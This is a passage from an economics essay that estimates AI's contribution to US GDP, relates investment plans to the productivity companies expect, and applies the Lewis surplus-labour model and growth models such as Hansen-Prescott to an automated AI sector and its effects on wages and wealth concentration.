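They then assume that half the computing goes to training and research and half to inference (running finished models for users). They set AI companies' service revenue at 1.5 times the cost of inference.

| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
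| Computing for training and research | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services (modelled) | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Minus electricity | 2.3 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Minus labour | 1.9 | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| Nominal AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

Nominal AI GDP grew by about 145% each year. American GDP was $29.2 trillion in 2024 and about $30.5 trillion in 2025, so AI's share rose from 0.35% to 0.8%.

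The assumed split between training and inference has little effect on these totals. If inference took 70% of the computing, AI GDP in 2025 would be about $268 billion, and if it took 30%, about $233 billion. The modelled revenue is a bigger weakness. In all three years, AI GDP is about 1.14 times the estimated value of computing, so its growth is almost entirely growth in computing. AI GDP would look much the same if customers paid for only a small part of that computing and investors paid for the rest. Korinek and McKelvey see one advantage in this, because their method counts services that companies give away free. But it also makes AI's rising share of GDP weaker evidence that buyers are moving their spending to AI.

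### The price index behind 2,600% growth

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year, or 27-fold. Most of the gap between this and nominal growth comes from their price index for inference, which uses prices from OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, and tracks the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. A new top level enters the index only in the month after it appears, so its arrival does not itself count as a price cut.

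The price per token (roughly a word fragment) fell by 97% a year. But models wrote answers about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer of a given quality fell by 94%, and a dollar bought about 16 times as much. Since spending rose nearly 2.5-fold, the quantity of inference rose about 39-fold a year. For training, one estimate is that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Combined with the growth in computing, this makes training output grow nearly ninefold a year.

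By these figures, AI GDP in 2025 was $31.2 trillion in 2023 dollars, slightly more than all of American GDP that year. AI did not actually produce more than the rest of the economy. The figure is so large because the index, as with cotton, partly uses earlier, much higher prices.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality gains would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if they had passed directly into final output. They call this an upper bound, but it depends on the choice of prices. The 2025 figure would be about 9 points at 2024 prices and less than 1 at 2025 prices.

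They also acknowledge that a better benchmark score may not make a model more useful, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. Their method combines spending estimated from costs with a price index based on selling prices, which works only if profit margins stay roughly constant, and little is known about those margins. They nonetheless think growth would still be extraordinary if they had somewhat overstated the quality gains. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he wrote the paper in his other roles.)

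The nominal figures matter more for the sector model. Under the CES rule for value shares, the nominal and real growth rates imply an elasticity of substitution of about 1.35. At that elasticity, AI's share could keep rising as its prices fall. Like the rough 1.25 for semiconductors, this estimate is probably too high, and it also treats spending on training as a response to lower prices.

Korinek and McKelvey compare AI with semiconductors too, and do not claim that errors in measuring AI greatly distort today's headline GDP. They expect AI to differ later because it could replace workers, whereas better chips mostly helped them. Buyers might then compare the price of AI with a human wage instead of the price of last year's model, and AI prices could stop falling. This seems possible, but competition between AI companies would still push prices down towards the cost of computing. Prices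 would stay near wages only if computing remained scarce.

### Data-centre spending and imported servers

Investment in data centres is easier to see in official data. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026) estimates for the research group Epoch AI that AI infrastructure spending was about 0.8% of US GDP in early 2026. Spending on all computing infrastructure was about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022. Epoch AI adds up data-centre construction, networking equipment and any spending on computers above its earlier trend, so the AI figure may include some ordinary office computers.

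This 0.8% matches AI GDP's share only by coincidence, since it measures purchases of machines, while AI GDP measures what the machines produce. The investment figure is also not a share of American production. If a company imports a $1 million server, investment and imports both rise by $1 million. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so GDP does not change.

Ignoring imports makes the AI boom look far more important to growth. The economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of the increase in American demand in the first half of 2025 to information processing equipment and software. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy found that technology investment added more than a percentage point to annualised growth in the first quarter, but only about 0.3 points after they subtracted technology imports. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points.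 Over the nine months, technology investment net of imports accounted for about a fifth of GDP growth.

Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* likewise finds that investment and imports roughly cancel, except in the second quarter. According to Carpinelli and colleagues, Goldman Sachs also points to the role of imports. But Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman's analysts thought in September 2025 that AI was driving meaningful growth, much of it hidden from standard indicators.

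Higher estimates sometimes include the wealth effect of rising share prices. People who feel richer because their shares have risen may spend more on restaurants and holidays. *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks (like Nvidia)* (Edwards, 2026) reports that analysts attribute a third of American growth to AI investment and this wealth effect combined. The extra spending is an effect of the boom, but the restaurants' output belongs to the old economy.

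### Nvidia's missing income

Subtracting imports also removes some American production from GDP by mistake, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). Suppose Nvidia pays a Taiwanese factory $10,000 to make a chip and sells the chip for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which puts it in a server and sells the server to an American data centre for $50,000. The accounts record $50,000 of investment and subtract $50,000 of imports, so the net effect on GDP is zero. But $30,000 of the import is the value of Nvidia's design work in the United States, and the accounts should record that amount as an export.

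The American accounts omit Nvidia's share because customs officials record only goods that cross the American border, and the server maker never pays separately for the design. Taiwan's accounts correctly leave out Nvidia's share too, so it is missing from every country's GDP. Epoch AI asked the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American accounts, to confirm this. The bureau replied that information on such overseas transactions is not available from customs documents or other sources.

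Epoch AI estimates that official figures have understated recent annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points, using Nvidia's American operating income as a stand-in for the missing value. That is as much as the net contribution that Carpinelli and colleagues found for early 2025. If Nvidia's income keeps growing exponentially, the gap could approach two percentage points by the end of 2028. The income appears in gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes, but that measure has other large errors, for example because people hide income from the tax authorities.

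Whether Nvidia belongs to the AI sector is partly a matter of definition. It earned about $120 billion in pre-tax income in the United States in the year to January 2026. Adding this to Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP would make the sector about 50% larger, bringing it to 1.2% of American GDP.

### The newest quarterly figures

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). AI-related investment was clearly strong. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first official estimate. Gross domestic income grew by 4.4%, so the fast growth does not seem to result from how statisticians measure spending.

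However, most of the growth was not directly due to AI. Consumer spending grew by 4.2%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). Consumer spending makes up more than two-thirds of the economy, so this increase contributed nearly three percentage points of growth before imports are subtracted.

The first estimate of total growth, published a month earlier, was 3.4%. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians had received new price data. The 0.9-point revision to total growth was larger than any net contribution from technology that Carpinelli and colleagues found for 2025. AI is easy to see in the investment figures, but its effect on total growth is still within the range of ordinary revisions.

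### What would happen if AI GDP kept growing at 145%

Suppose nominal AI GDP keeps growing at its 2025 rate while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year in current prices. By the share formula, AI's share of GDP would then rise from 0.8% in 2025 to about 38% in 2030 and pass one half in 2031. Counting Nvidia as part of the sector would bring the crossover forward by less than six months.

This projection is a poor forecast, but it helps test which premise has to fail. By 2031, the sector would use more than 900 times as much computing as in 2025, and its electricity bill would be nearly 70 times as large. Power, chips and finance could each run short well before then. Customers or investors would also have to pay for about $54 trillion of AI output a year, far more than the American economy produced in 2025. Companies' software budgets could hardly cover that, so AI would have to take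 over work they now pay people to do, or create enormous new demand.

A fairly modest slowdown would prevent the crossover. If the sector's continuous growth rate fell each year by 10% of its previous value, starting in 2027, AI's share would still pass one half in about 2033. If it fell by 20% a year, the share would peak at about 28% around 2041.

Investment plans suggest some slowdown is coming. The combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose by 69% in 2025, and company forecasts imply a rise of 98% in 2026, but estimates for 2027 imply a rise of only 44%. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports these figures and uses them to work out how productive the companies expect AI to be.

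### What investment plans imply about productivity

The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. They plan to invest about $755 billion in 2026, or 2.4% of American GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom. These totals are worldwide and include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output depends on its capital, K, and its productivity, z:

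Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

A rational company keeps adding capital until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. In the model, the most profitable amount of capital is proportional to productivity, so if AI becomes twice as productive, companies want twice as much AI capital. The size of a surge in investment therefore indicates how much more productive they think AI has become.

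Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses 25% of its value each year and that investment in 2022 only replaced what wore out. This puts the original capital at 155/0.25, or $620 billion. They expect the companies to invest $2,452 billion in total over 2024–2027. That money has to raise the capital to its new level and then replace a quarter of it in each of the three following years:

productivity multiple = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7

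For the spending to pay off, AI productivity must therefore have risen to about 2.7 times its earlier level. Nearly half of the investment is for 2027, for which no company has given formal guidance, but if spending that year only matched 2026, the required multiple would still be about 2.4.

They call such a jump a boom, and assume a 50% chance of another one of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. The three possible outcomes are:

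| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output | Total gain in GDP from AI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances to represent the greatest possible uncertainty and did not estimate them from data. Even the moderate scenario is far more optimistic than the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise TFP by about 0.7% over ten years.

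The shares follow almost directly from the sector's estimated size before the first boom, 3.1% of output. Each boom multiplies the ratio of the sector's output to the rest of the economy's by about 2.7. But at its starting size, the sector produces about $870 billion a year, roughly 20 times Korinek and McKelvey's figure for AI GDP in 2023, because it includes everything the five companies' capital produces.

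A narrower definition would make the AI sector smaller at the start but its boom larger. If half of the companies' 2022 investment had nothing to do with AI and that half stayed constant, the same calculation would give a boom of about 4.4. AI's share would be about 6% in the moderate scenario and 57% in the singularity scenario, so the definition matters most when there are several booms.

The model also adds the two sectors' outputs together without letting the relative price of AI fall. Companies invest to earn revenue, so the multiple of 2.7 is best read as a rise in the value of AI output after any price cuts, and it can therefore be consistent with Korinek and McKelvey's 27-fold annual growth. The model keeps the rest of the economy's output fixed, so it leaves out both ordinary growth elsewhere and any business that AI takes from other firms.

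Wachter and Wachter put the chance of a boom at 4% a year after 2030, a figure they derive from stock prices. In May 2026, the dividend yield on large American companies was consistent with long-run dividend growth of about 7% a year, and they choose the probability that makes the AI sector grow at that rate. By 2050, AI raises GDP by 30% on average in the moderate scenario and by 231% in the singularity scenario. These figures are much more speculative, because Wachter and Wachter use the expected growth of the whole stock market to predict the growth of one sector.

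The method depends on companies investing sensibly. As Wachter and Wachter acknowledge, it measures the boom managers believe in, which may not have happened. In the 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers turned out to need. AI companies could also overinvest without misjudging the technology, if each expects to win a market that only one or two can dominate. When Wachter and Wachter apply the calculation to each company separately, the multiple ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

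The bias could also go the other way, because cautious managers or companies protecting a monopoly would invest too little. But if customers do not want to pay for much more AI, companies will cut their investment and the projected GDP gains will shrink. Investors have become less confident since the spring. Reuters reported an AI-led fall in share prices in November 2026, and economists warned that investment could slow because of doubts about AI companies' valuations.

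## Industry growing on surplus farm labour, and an AI sector that hires few people

A fast-growing sector usually has to compete for workers, and the higher wages it pays reduce the profits that finance its growth. In *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, Lewis (1954) described a case in which wages don't rise this way for a long time, because the old economy has more workers than it can use. His model offers a reason why a new sector could keep its growth rate as it grows, which Hanson simply assumes in his equations.

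### Two sectors and one wage

Lewis divides a poor country's economy into a capitalist sector and a subsistence sector. In the capitalist sector, private or state owners invest in equipment and buildings and hire workers for profit. The subsistence sector is everything else, mainly family farms, but also porters, street traders and servants. Plantations belong to the capitalist sector, so the division isn't simply between industry and farming.

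Many workers in the subsistence sector are surplus labour, meaning they could leave with little or no loss of output. If one brother leaves a very small farm, the others can work harder and bring in the same harvest. A market with half as many stalls would sell about as much. In Barbados, 16% of the population worked in domestic service, and Lewis thought custom obliged the rich in such countries to keep more servants than they needed. He also counted as surplus labour women who worked at home and would take paid jobs, and the people added to the population as death rates fell.

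To attract these people, employers must pay them more than they would earn by staying where they are. Lewis says the gap is usually 30% or more, partly because towns are expensive and partly, perhaps, because factory life is more regimented. At that wage, many more people want jobs than the capitalist sector offers, so it can expand without raising pay. Each extra worker who shares the same equipment adds less output than the one before, so employers stop hiring when the last worker's addition to output, called the marginal product of labour, just covers the wage. They reinvest part of their profits in more equipment, which makes it worth hiring more people at the same wage.

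### Three rounds of reinvestment

Suppose that 920 people in the subsistence sector produce £100 each a year, and that their total output stays at £92,000 when some of them leave. The capitalist sector pays each worker £130 a year, and its annual output in pounds is the square root of 104 × capital × workers. With £52,000 of capital, the 80th worker adds £130 of output and a 120th would add only about £106, so employers hire 80 people. The sector then produces £20,800 a year, half of it wages and half profit, so capital earns 20% a year. Owners reinvest half of their profits, and for simplicity the equipment never wears out.

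| Year | Capital | Workers | Output | Profits | Reinvested | Saving as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £52,000 | 80 | £20,800 | £10,400 | £5,200 | 4.6% |
| 1 | £57,200 | 88 | £22,880 | £11,440 | £5,720 | 5.0% |
| 2 | £62,920 | 97 | £25,168 | £12,584 | £6,292 | 5.4% |
| 3 | £69,212 | 106 | £27,685 | £13,842 | £6,921 | 5.8% |

Because the wage is fixed, employers keep using £650 of capital per worker and capital keeps earning 20%, so the capitalist sector keeps growing by 10% a year. The whole economy grows by less than 2% in the first year and by nearly 5% a year after 15 years.

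By then saving has reached 12% of national income. Lewis considered this rise, from 4 or 5% of income to 12 or 15%, the central problem of development economics. His explanation was that business owners save a lot, so saving rises as profits become a larger part of national income. In the example, owners reinvest half of their profits throughout, and only the size of their sector changes. Lewis doubted that people become thriftier, since the English rich, judging by the novels, spent no less on country houses and the like in 1800 than in 1700. He also didn't think that poor countries save little because they are poor, since the richest tenth of the population in countries with surplus labour may receive 40% of national income. Much of that income is rent, which landlords mostly spend.

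### How the surplus runs out

Surplus labour disappears if capital grows faster than the population for long enough. Lewis supposes that a country has to invest 3% of its income to employ 1% more people. Investing 12% would then provide jobs for a population growing by 4% a year. Western Europe's population grew by only about 1% a year when it industrialised. At this turning point, employers can no longer find enough workers at the old wage and have to pay more.

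In the example, if the wage doubled to £260, the return on capital would halve to 10% and the sector's growth would fall to 5% a year. Only better technology could make up the difference. Wages can also start to rise while there is still surplus labour, for instance because the farm's output now feeds fewer people, peasants adopt better seeds, or food gets more expensive. Employers can postpone the turning point by bringing in immigrants or investing in countries that still have surplus labour.

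Gustav Ranis and John Fei divided the process into three stages in 1961. They assumed that farm workers customarily receive the average product of farm work, even if the last worker adds almost nothing. In the first stage, people can leave farming without reducing food output. In the second, those who leave had been producing something, though less than they received, so food becomes scarcer in the towns. In the third, farm workers produce at least as much as the customary wage, and farms have to compete with industry to keep them. Economists have used "turning point" for the start of the second stage and for the start of the third, which makes it harder to agree on when a country reached it.

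### Did farms really have workers to spare?

Theodore Schultz tested the idea of surplus farm labour in 1964 using India's influenza epidemic of 1918–19. He estimated that the epidemic killed about 8% of the farm workforce, and the area of land sown afterwards was about 4% smaller. He argued that the area would not have fallen if many farm workers had been surplus. Amartya Sen replied in 1967 that an epidemic is a poor guide to what happens when workers leave for factories. Influenza could kill most of the adults in one family and spare the family next door, whose spare workers did not automatically take over the empty fields. People who leave for jobs are more likely to come from families that can manage without them.

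Lewis wrote in 1968 that an hour of farm work surely produces something. But he believed that about 10% of unskilled workers outside the capitalist sector in India or Egypt could leave without much loss of output, because the rest would work longer. In the example, that is 92 people, and the capitalist sector would hire them all within about eight years. He also pointed out that his model requires only a large supply of people willing to work at the going wage, not a marginal product of zero. This is a fair defence, but if the marginal product is above zero, the country gains less from the expansion because it loses some farm output with each worker who leaves.

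Gollin (2014), in *The Lewis Model*, reviewed sixty years of evidence and found the model right in outline and mostly wrong in its details. He agrees that poor countries contain islands of high productivity. Output per worker outside farming is about four times as high in countries near the top of the world income distribution as in countries near the bottom, compared with about 45 times as high in farming. But household surveys almost always find that extra work yields something, even for children and the elderly. Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig estimated in 2010 that about 20% of India's farm workforce was surplus, but only if farms could merge until they reached an efficient size. In that case, the workers remain on farms because something prevents the mergers, and higher wages in town would not be enough to draw them away without reducing farm output.

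The model also implies that profits should take a growing share of national income until the turning point. Gollin cites work by Alwyn Young in which the shares of capital and labour stayed roughly flat in China from 1978 to 1997, and in four other East Asian economies from 1960 to 1990. These countries seem to fit Lewis best, so this is probably the strongest evidence against taking the model literally. Their industries still grew very fast, so a new sector can evidently expand for decades while wages rise, as long as its productivity rises too.

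Economists also disagree about when China reached its turning point. Xiaobo Zhang, Jin Yang and Shenglin Wang argued in 2010 that China had already reached it. They found that wages in the poor province of Gansu had been rising quickly since about 2003, even in the slack farming season. Mitali Das and Papa N'Diaye of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2013 how many surplus workers were left and expected the turning point between 2020 and 2025. Both sets of evidence could be correct. Many surplus farm workers were older, had families to look after, or could not use city schools and clinics because they were registered in a village, so employers could run short of willing migrants long before the surplus was gone.

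### A new sector that copies its workers

Now suppose the capitalist sector's workers are copies of software and robots. In the example, a machine that costs £650 does one worker's job. An owner spends £1,300 per job, half on equipment and half on the machine worker, but keeps all of the £260 the job produces. The return is still 20%, and if owners reinvest half, the sector still grows by 10% a year. Cheap labour is even more plentiful than in Lewis's model, because the sector can buy or build workers instead of waiting for people to leave their farms.

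The AI sector's growth can also speed up. If the price of a machine worker falls by three quarters, owners use more of them with each piece of equipment, the return doubles to 40%, and the sector grows by 20% a year. In Lewis's model, by contrast, the cost of labour can only stay the same or rise.

When machines do the work, the new sector hires nobody from the farms. Human workers received half of the sector's output as wages, and each new employee earned 30% more than before. With machines, all the output goes to the owners, so the sector no longer spreads its gains through pay as it grows. When it runs short of something, there is no reason to expect it to be ordinary workers, so the general rise in wages at the turning point disappears too.

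Today's AI sector is already closer to the machine version. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025, wages are only about 4% of the sector's value added, if value added includes wages. This is weak evidence, because the labour cost is about 5% of the value of computing in every year, so it appears to be assumed rather than based on a count of employees. The labour cost also leaves out the people who build data centres and make chips.

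A machine sector could add to the labour surplus. Lewis describes how cheap factory cloth ruined India's hand weavers in the early nineteenth century and left more people without productive work. He rejected Karl Marx's view that capital accumulation creates ever more unemployment, because accumulation had reduced the number of people without proper jobs. But the factories he was writing about needed workers, so their record is weak evidence of what would happen with machines that can run a factory without them.

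### A race between automation and capital

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines take over work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can do. The model divides all work into many small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can steadily do harder tasks. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, the tasks are complements, and people and machines are interchangeable in the tasks both can do.

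Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, and measure capital, K, by the number of workers it could replace. With L workers, labour is scarce if:

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

If machines can do 90% of tasks, for example, people work only on the tasks machines can't do when there are enough machines to replace more than nine people per worker. People then earn more than a machine. With fewer machines, the remaining human tasks don't keep everyone busy, so some people have to do jobs that machines could do just as well, and competition pushes all wages down to what a machine earns.

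Automation can raise wages and then abruptly lower them. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, there are enough machines to do the work of ten people for every worker, and the tasks are strong complements. Wages rise nearly sevenfold as the share of tasks machines can do grows to a little over 80%. They then fall by about 85% before that share reaches 91%. Total output rises throughout.

Over time, wages depend on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation:

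| Scenario | Which tasks machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, never all | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | All within 20 years | Rise, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All within five years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Bout of automation | Many quickly, then a long tail of hard tasks more slowly | Collapse, then recover |

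The bout of automation is closest to Lewis's story. Machines suddenly become able to do so many tasks that labour is in surplus. Owners keep investing until they have enough machines for those tasks. Labour then becomes scarce again, and wages rise with output. Suppose there are enough machines to replace ten people per worker when automation jumps to 95% of tasks. The turning point comes when there are enough to replace 19, which takes just under seven years if capital grows by 10% a year. As *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out, wages can therefore fall even if machines never take over every task.

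In the AGI scenarios, this turning point never comes, because once machines can do everything, no amount of capital makes people scarce. Wages fall to what a machine earns, which need not be zero and could rise if automated research makes both machines and people more productive. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. If there were enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce.

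These scenarios show what wages depend on, but they are not forecasts. The periods of 5 and 20 years come from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Whether wages rise forever or collapse depends on how many very hard tasks there are, which nobody has measured.

### Computing in place of surplus labour

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but every running copy needs chips and electricity. For an AI sector, the equivalent of surplus labour is therefore whatever lets it buy more of these without driving up their price: chip factories that can expand, sites that nobody else wants, and power that other users can spare. As long as computing doesn't get more expensive, each round of reinvestment buys proportionally more copies.

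If that slack ran out, chip rental prices would rise, and so would electricity prices near data centres. AI companies would keep less of their revenue, and the owners of chip factories, power stations and suitable land would receive more. Lewis recalls that David Ricardo feared a similar economy, in which labour stays cheap but employers pay ever higher rents to landlords. Electricians and chip engineers could also enjoy a boom like that of the hand weavers in the 1790s, which ended once enough people had learned the trade.

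A shortage of computing may not last either. Korinek and Suh expect that computing could earn very high returns until companies have built enough of it, and then the same returns as any other capital. If the scarce input is one that nobody can make more of, such as a mineral, growth in their model eventually stops. Wages still collapse, because the scarcity benefits the mineral's owners. So a slowdown in the AI sector would not by itself restore demand for workers. Restoring it requires important tasks that only people can do.

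### Who owns the machines

When a new sector pays little in wages, people share in its growth mainly by owning part of it, by buying its cheaper goods, or through taxes. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt the process. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that he was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated more capital, workers became scarcer relative to machines, so wages rose and returns fell. But once machines can replace workers, this correction stops, and owners' share of income approaches 100%.

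Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of wealth earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. They expect it to become even more unequal than that, because company shares should gain much more from automation than ordinary houses. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1%.

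Differences in saving would then compound. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20% a year. The first reinvests half of its income, and the second reinvests three quarters. After 50 years, the second family is about nine times as rich as the first. Today a family that has spent its fortune can recover by working, but it could not if wages were a negligible part of income.

The same reasoning applies to countries. Over roughly the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment and methods made underused workers far more productive. Lewis described roughly this process. Full automation would end this catch-up growth, since investors would no longer need those workers. Natural resources would make up for little of the loss, as they earn only about 5% of world income. Trammell and Patel therefore propose a steeply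 progressive tax on capital. Countries would have to coordinate it, because owners could otherwise build their next robot factory wherever taxes are lowest.

Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that labour's share of income vanishes only if investment stays profitable no matter how much capital already exists. Owners stop accumulating if the return no longer covers depreciation and the reward savers demand for waiting, which could happen if land runs short. Rapid progress makes this more likely, because a better chip next year reduces the value of this year's. A study that Trammell and Patel themselves cite found that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, depreciate by 30% a year. At that rate, the machine workers in the example, which earned 20%, would not be worth buying. This is a strong objection to the claim that accumulation must continue until owners receive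 all income, but it offers workers less reassurance, since a shortage of land would raise landowners' income first.

Ben Thompson replied to the essay in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to imagine AI that dominates everything while property laws never change. A commenter on the essay goes further, predicting that AI systems will end up owning the capital themselves. Both arguments make it doubtful that today's shareholders would keep their claims for a century, but they give no reason to expect wage earners to do any better.

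Thompson also points out that people created valuable new work after machines displaced them from farming. That is the best historical reason to doubt that labour will lose its value. But in Lewis's account, displaced workers prospered because employers in a growing sector wanted to hire them. The precedent applies to AI only if the new work is something machines do badly or something customers would rather pay a person to do.

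## Two technologies in one economy, from Malthusian stagnation to modern growth

Lewis's model assumes a capitalist sector already exists, so it doesn't explain why such a sector appears after thousands of years without one. *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 2002) offers an explanation that requires no change in people's behaviour. In its model, two production methods are available throughout history, one that needs land and one that doesn't, and both keep improving. Firms use only the method that needs land until the other becomes cheap enough to compete, and living standards then start to rise.

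Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows when living standards rise, and that on a fixed amount of land, the extra people push living standards back down. Robert Solow's growth model, from the 1950s, leaves out land, so living standards can rise for as long as technology improves.

### One good from farms or factories

Both technologies make the same good, which people can consume or turn into capital. Hansen and Prescott think of them as family farms and factories:

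farm output = A_M × K^φ × N^μ × L^(1−φ−μ)

factory output = A_S × K^θ × N^(1−θ)

K is the capital that each technology uses, N is its workers, and L is land. A_M and A_S are the two technologies' levels of TFP. Each exponent is the share of a technology's income that goes to that input. Doubling workers and capital doubles output in factories but less than doubles it on farms, because the amount of land is fixed.

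Some farming always pays, because a few workers with all the land to themselves would each produce a great deal. Factories pay only if:

A_S > (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1 − θ))^(1−θ)

Here w is the wage and r is the rent on a unit of capital. The right-hand side is the cost of making one unit of output with the cheapest mix of workers and capital if A_S were 1. Dividing it by A_S gives the actual cost, measured in units of the same good, so a factory is worth opening only if it makes more than it costs to run.

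*Dynamic General Equilibrium Modeling of Long and Short-Run Historical Events* (Hansen, Ohanian and Ozturk, 2020) fits the model to English data for 1245–1845 in 25-year periods, with θ set at 0.35. In the farm-only economy, a worker earns 35.75 per period and a unit of capital earns about 1.97, so the right-hand side is (1.97/0.35)^0.35 × (35.75/0.65)^0.65, or about 24.8. If factory productivity were 20, each unit of output would cost 1.24 units to make, so nobody would build a factory. At a productivity of 25, the cost falls to 0.99 and factories open.

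### Why the threshold hardly moves

Factories can catch up with farms without improving faster, because population growth offsets the effect of farm progress on wages. If farm productivity rises by 1%, wages rise at first, the population grows and the extra workers crowd the land until the wage is back where it started. When land's share of farm income is 25%, as in Hansen and colleagues' version, this takes about 4% more people. In the long run, farm progress increases the population but leaves wages and the rent on capital unchanged. Factory productivity therefore only has to pass a fixed threshold, even if farm productivity is growing too (lecture notes from HSE, a Russian university, 2013).

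English farm productivity peaked around 1445 in Hansen and colleagues' data and then fell. When they reran their model as if productivity had kept rising, factories still opened in 1745, because higher farm productivity led to a larger population. This result fits poorly with the paper's introduction, which says that three centuries of stagnant farm productivity gave newer methods time to catch up.

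The threshold can still move for a century or so. According to the 1998 draft of *Malthus to Solow*, plague left England's population about a third below trend between 1410 and 1510, and real wages were more than 50% above normal. Factories also need workers, so higher wages make them less profitable and raise the threshold. If wages rose by half and the rent on capital stayed the same, the threshold would rise from 24.8 to about 32.

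### The simulated transition

In the draft, Hansen and Prescott use periods of 35 years. Labour receives 60% of the income from both technologies. Land receives 30% of farm income and capital 10%, while capital receives the other 40% of factory income. They set farm productivity growth at just under 0.1% a year so that the model matches English population growth of 0.3% a year before 1800. They set factory productivity growth at 1.2% a year so that the model matches income growth in industrial countries after the Second World War.

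Population growth rises with consumption per person until people consume twice as much as in the farm-only economy, at which point the population doubles every 35 years. Growth then falls as consumption rises further, reaching zero when people consume 18 times as much as in the farm-only economy. Hansen and Prescott took this pattern from data collected by the economist Robert Lucas, and they don't explain why population growth eventually falls.

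About 105 years, or three generations, after the first factories open, less than 1% of workers and capital remain on farms. The transition takes somewhat longer in Hansen and colleagues' version. Factories employ 12% of workers and use 31% of capital in 1745, the first period in which they operate. Their share of capital passes 95% in 1870, and their share of workers does so in 1895.

The model assumes that everyone uses the land technology until 1745, but most male workers in England were already outside farming by 1750. To match England, the land technology would have to include much of the non-farming economy, as Hanson's old mode did.

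The model fits the data on land prices better. Hansen and Prescott report that the value of American farmland fell from 88% of a year's GDP in 1870 to 9% in 1990, and in their simulation the value of land also falls relative to output. But the shift in spending away from food would lower the relative value of land in any growing economy, so this result doesn't distinguish their explanation from others.

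### Why growth rises as land's share falls

If capital grows as fast as output, the production functions imply:

growth of output per worker = (TFP growth − land's share × population growth) / (1 − capital's share)

With the draft's figures, living standards on farms do not grow, because population growth of 0.3% a year times land's share of 0.3 cancels TFP growth of 0.09%. In factories land's share is zero, so population growth no longer holds living standards back, and they grow by 2% a year (TFP growth of 1.2% divided by labor's share of 0.6). As workers and capital move into factories, growth in living standards across the whole economy rises from zero to 2% a year.

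Escaping the dependence on land accounts for only a little of this increase. If factory productivity grew as slowly as farm productivity, living standards would still rise, but only by 0.09%/0.6, or 0.15% a year. The rest of modern growth in the model comes from factory productivity, which is assumed to grow 13 times as fast. The model therefore better explains why growth began than why it became so fast.

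### A technology that lies unused

In Hanson's fits to world output, industry was already growing two million years ago but was too small to matter. In Hansen and Prescott's model, by contrast, factories produce nothing until they are profitable. In Hansen and colleagues' simulation, the factory share of output then rises from zero to 12% within one 25-year period. An observer in 1740 could not have foreseen this change even with perfect output statistics, and would have had to work out what a factory would cost to run if somebody built one.

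The sudden start contradicts the premise that the new sector exists early at small scale, but it arises partly because the model simplifies by giving every factory the same costs. If costs differed between trades and places, entrepreneurs would build the first factories where the advantage was greatest, as they did in cotton spinning, and a small new sector would exist for some time before factories appeared elsewhere.

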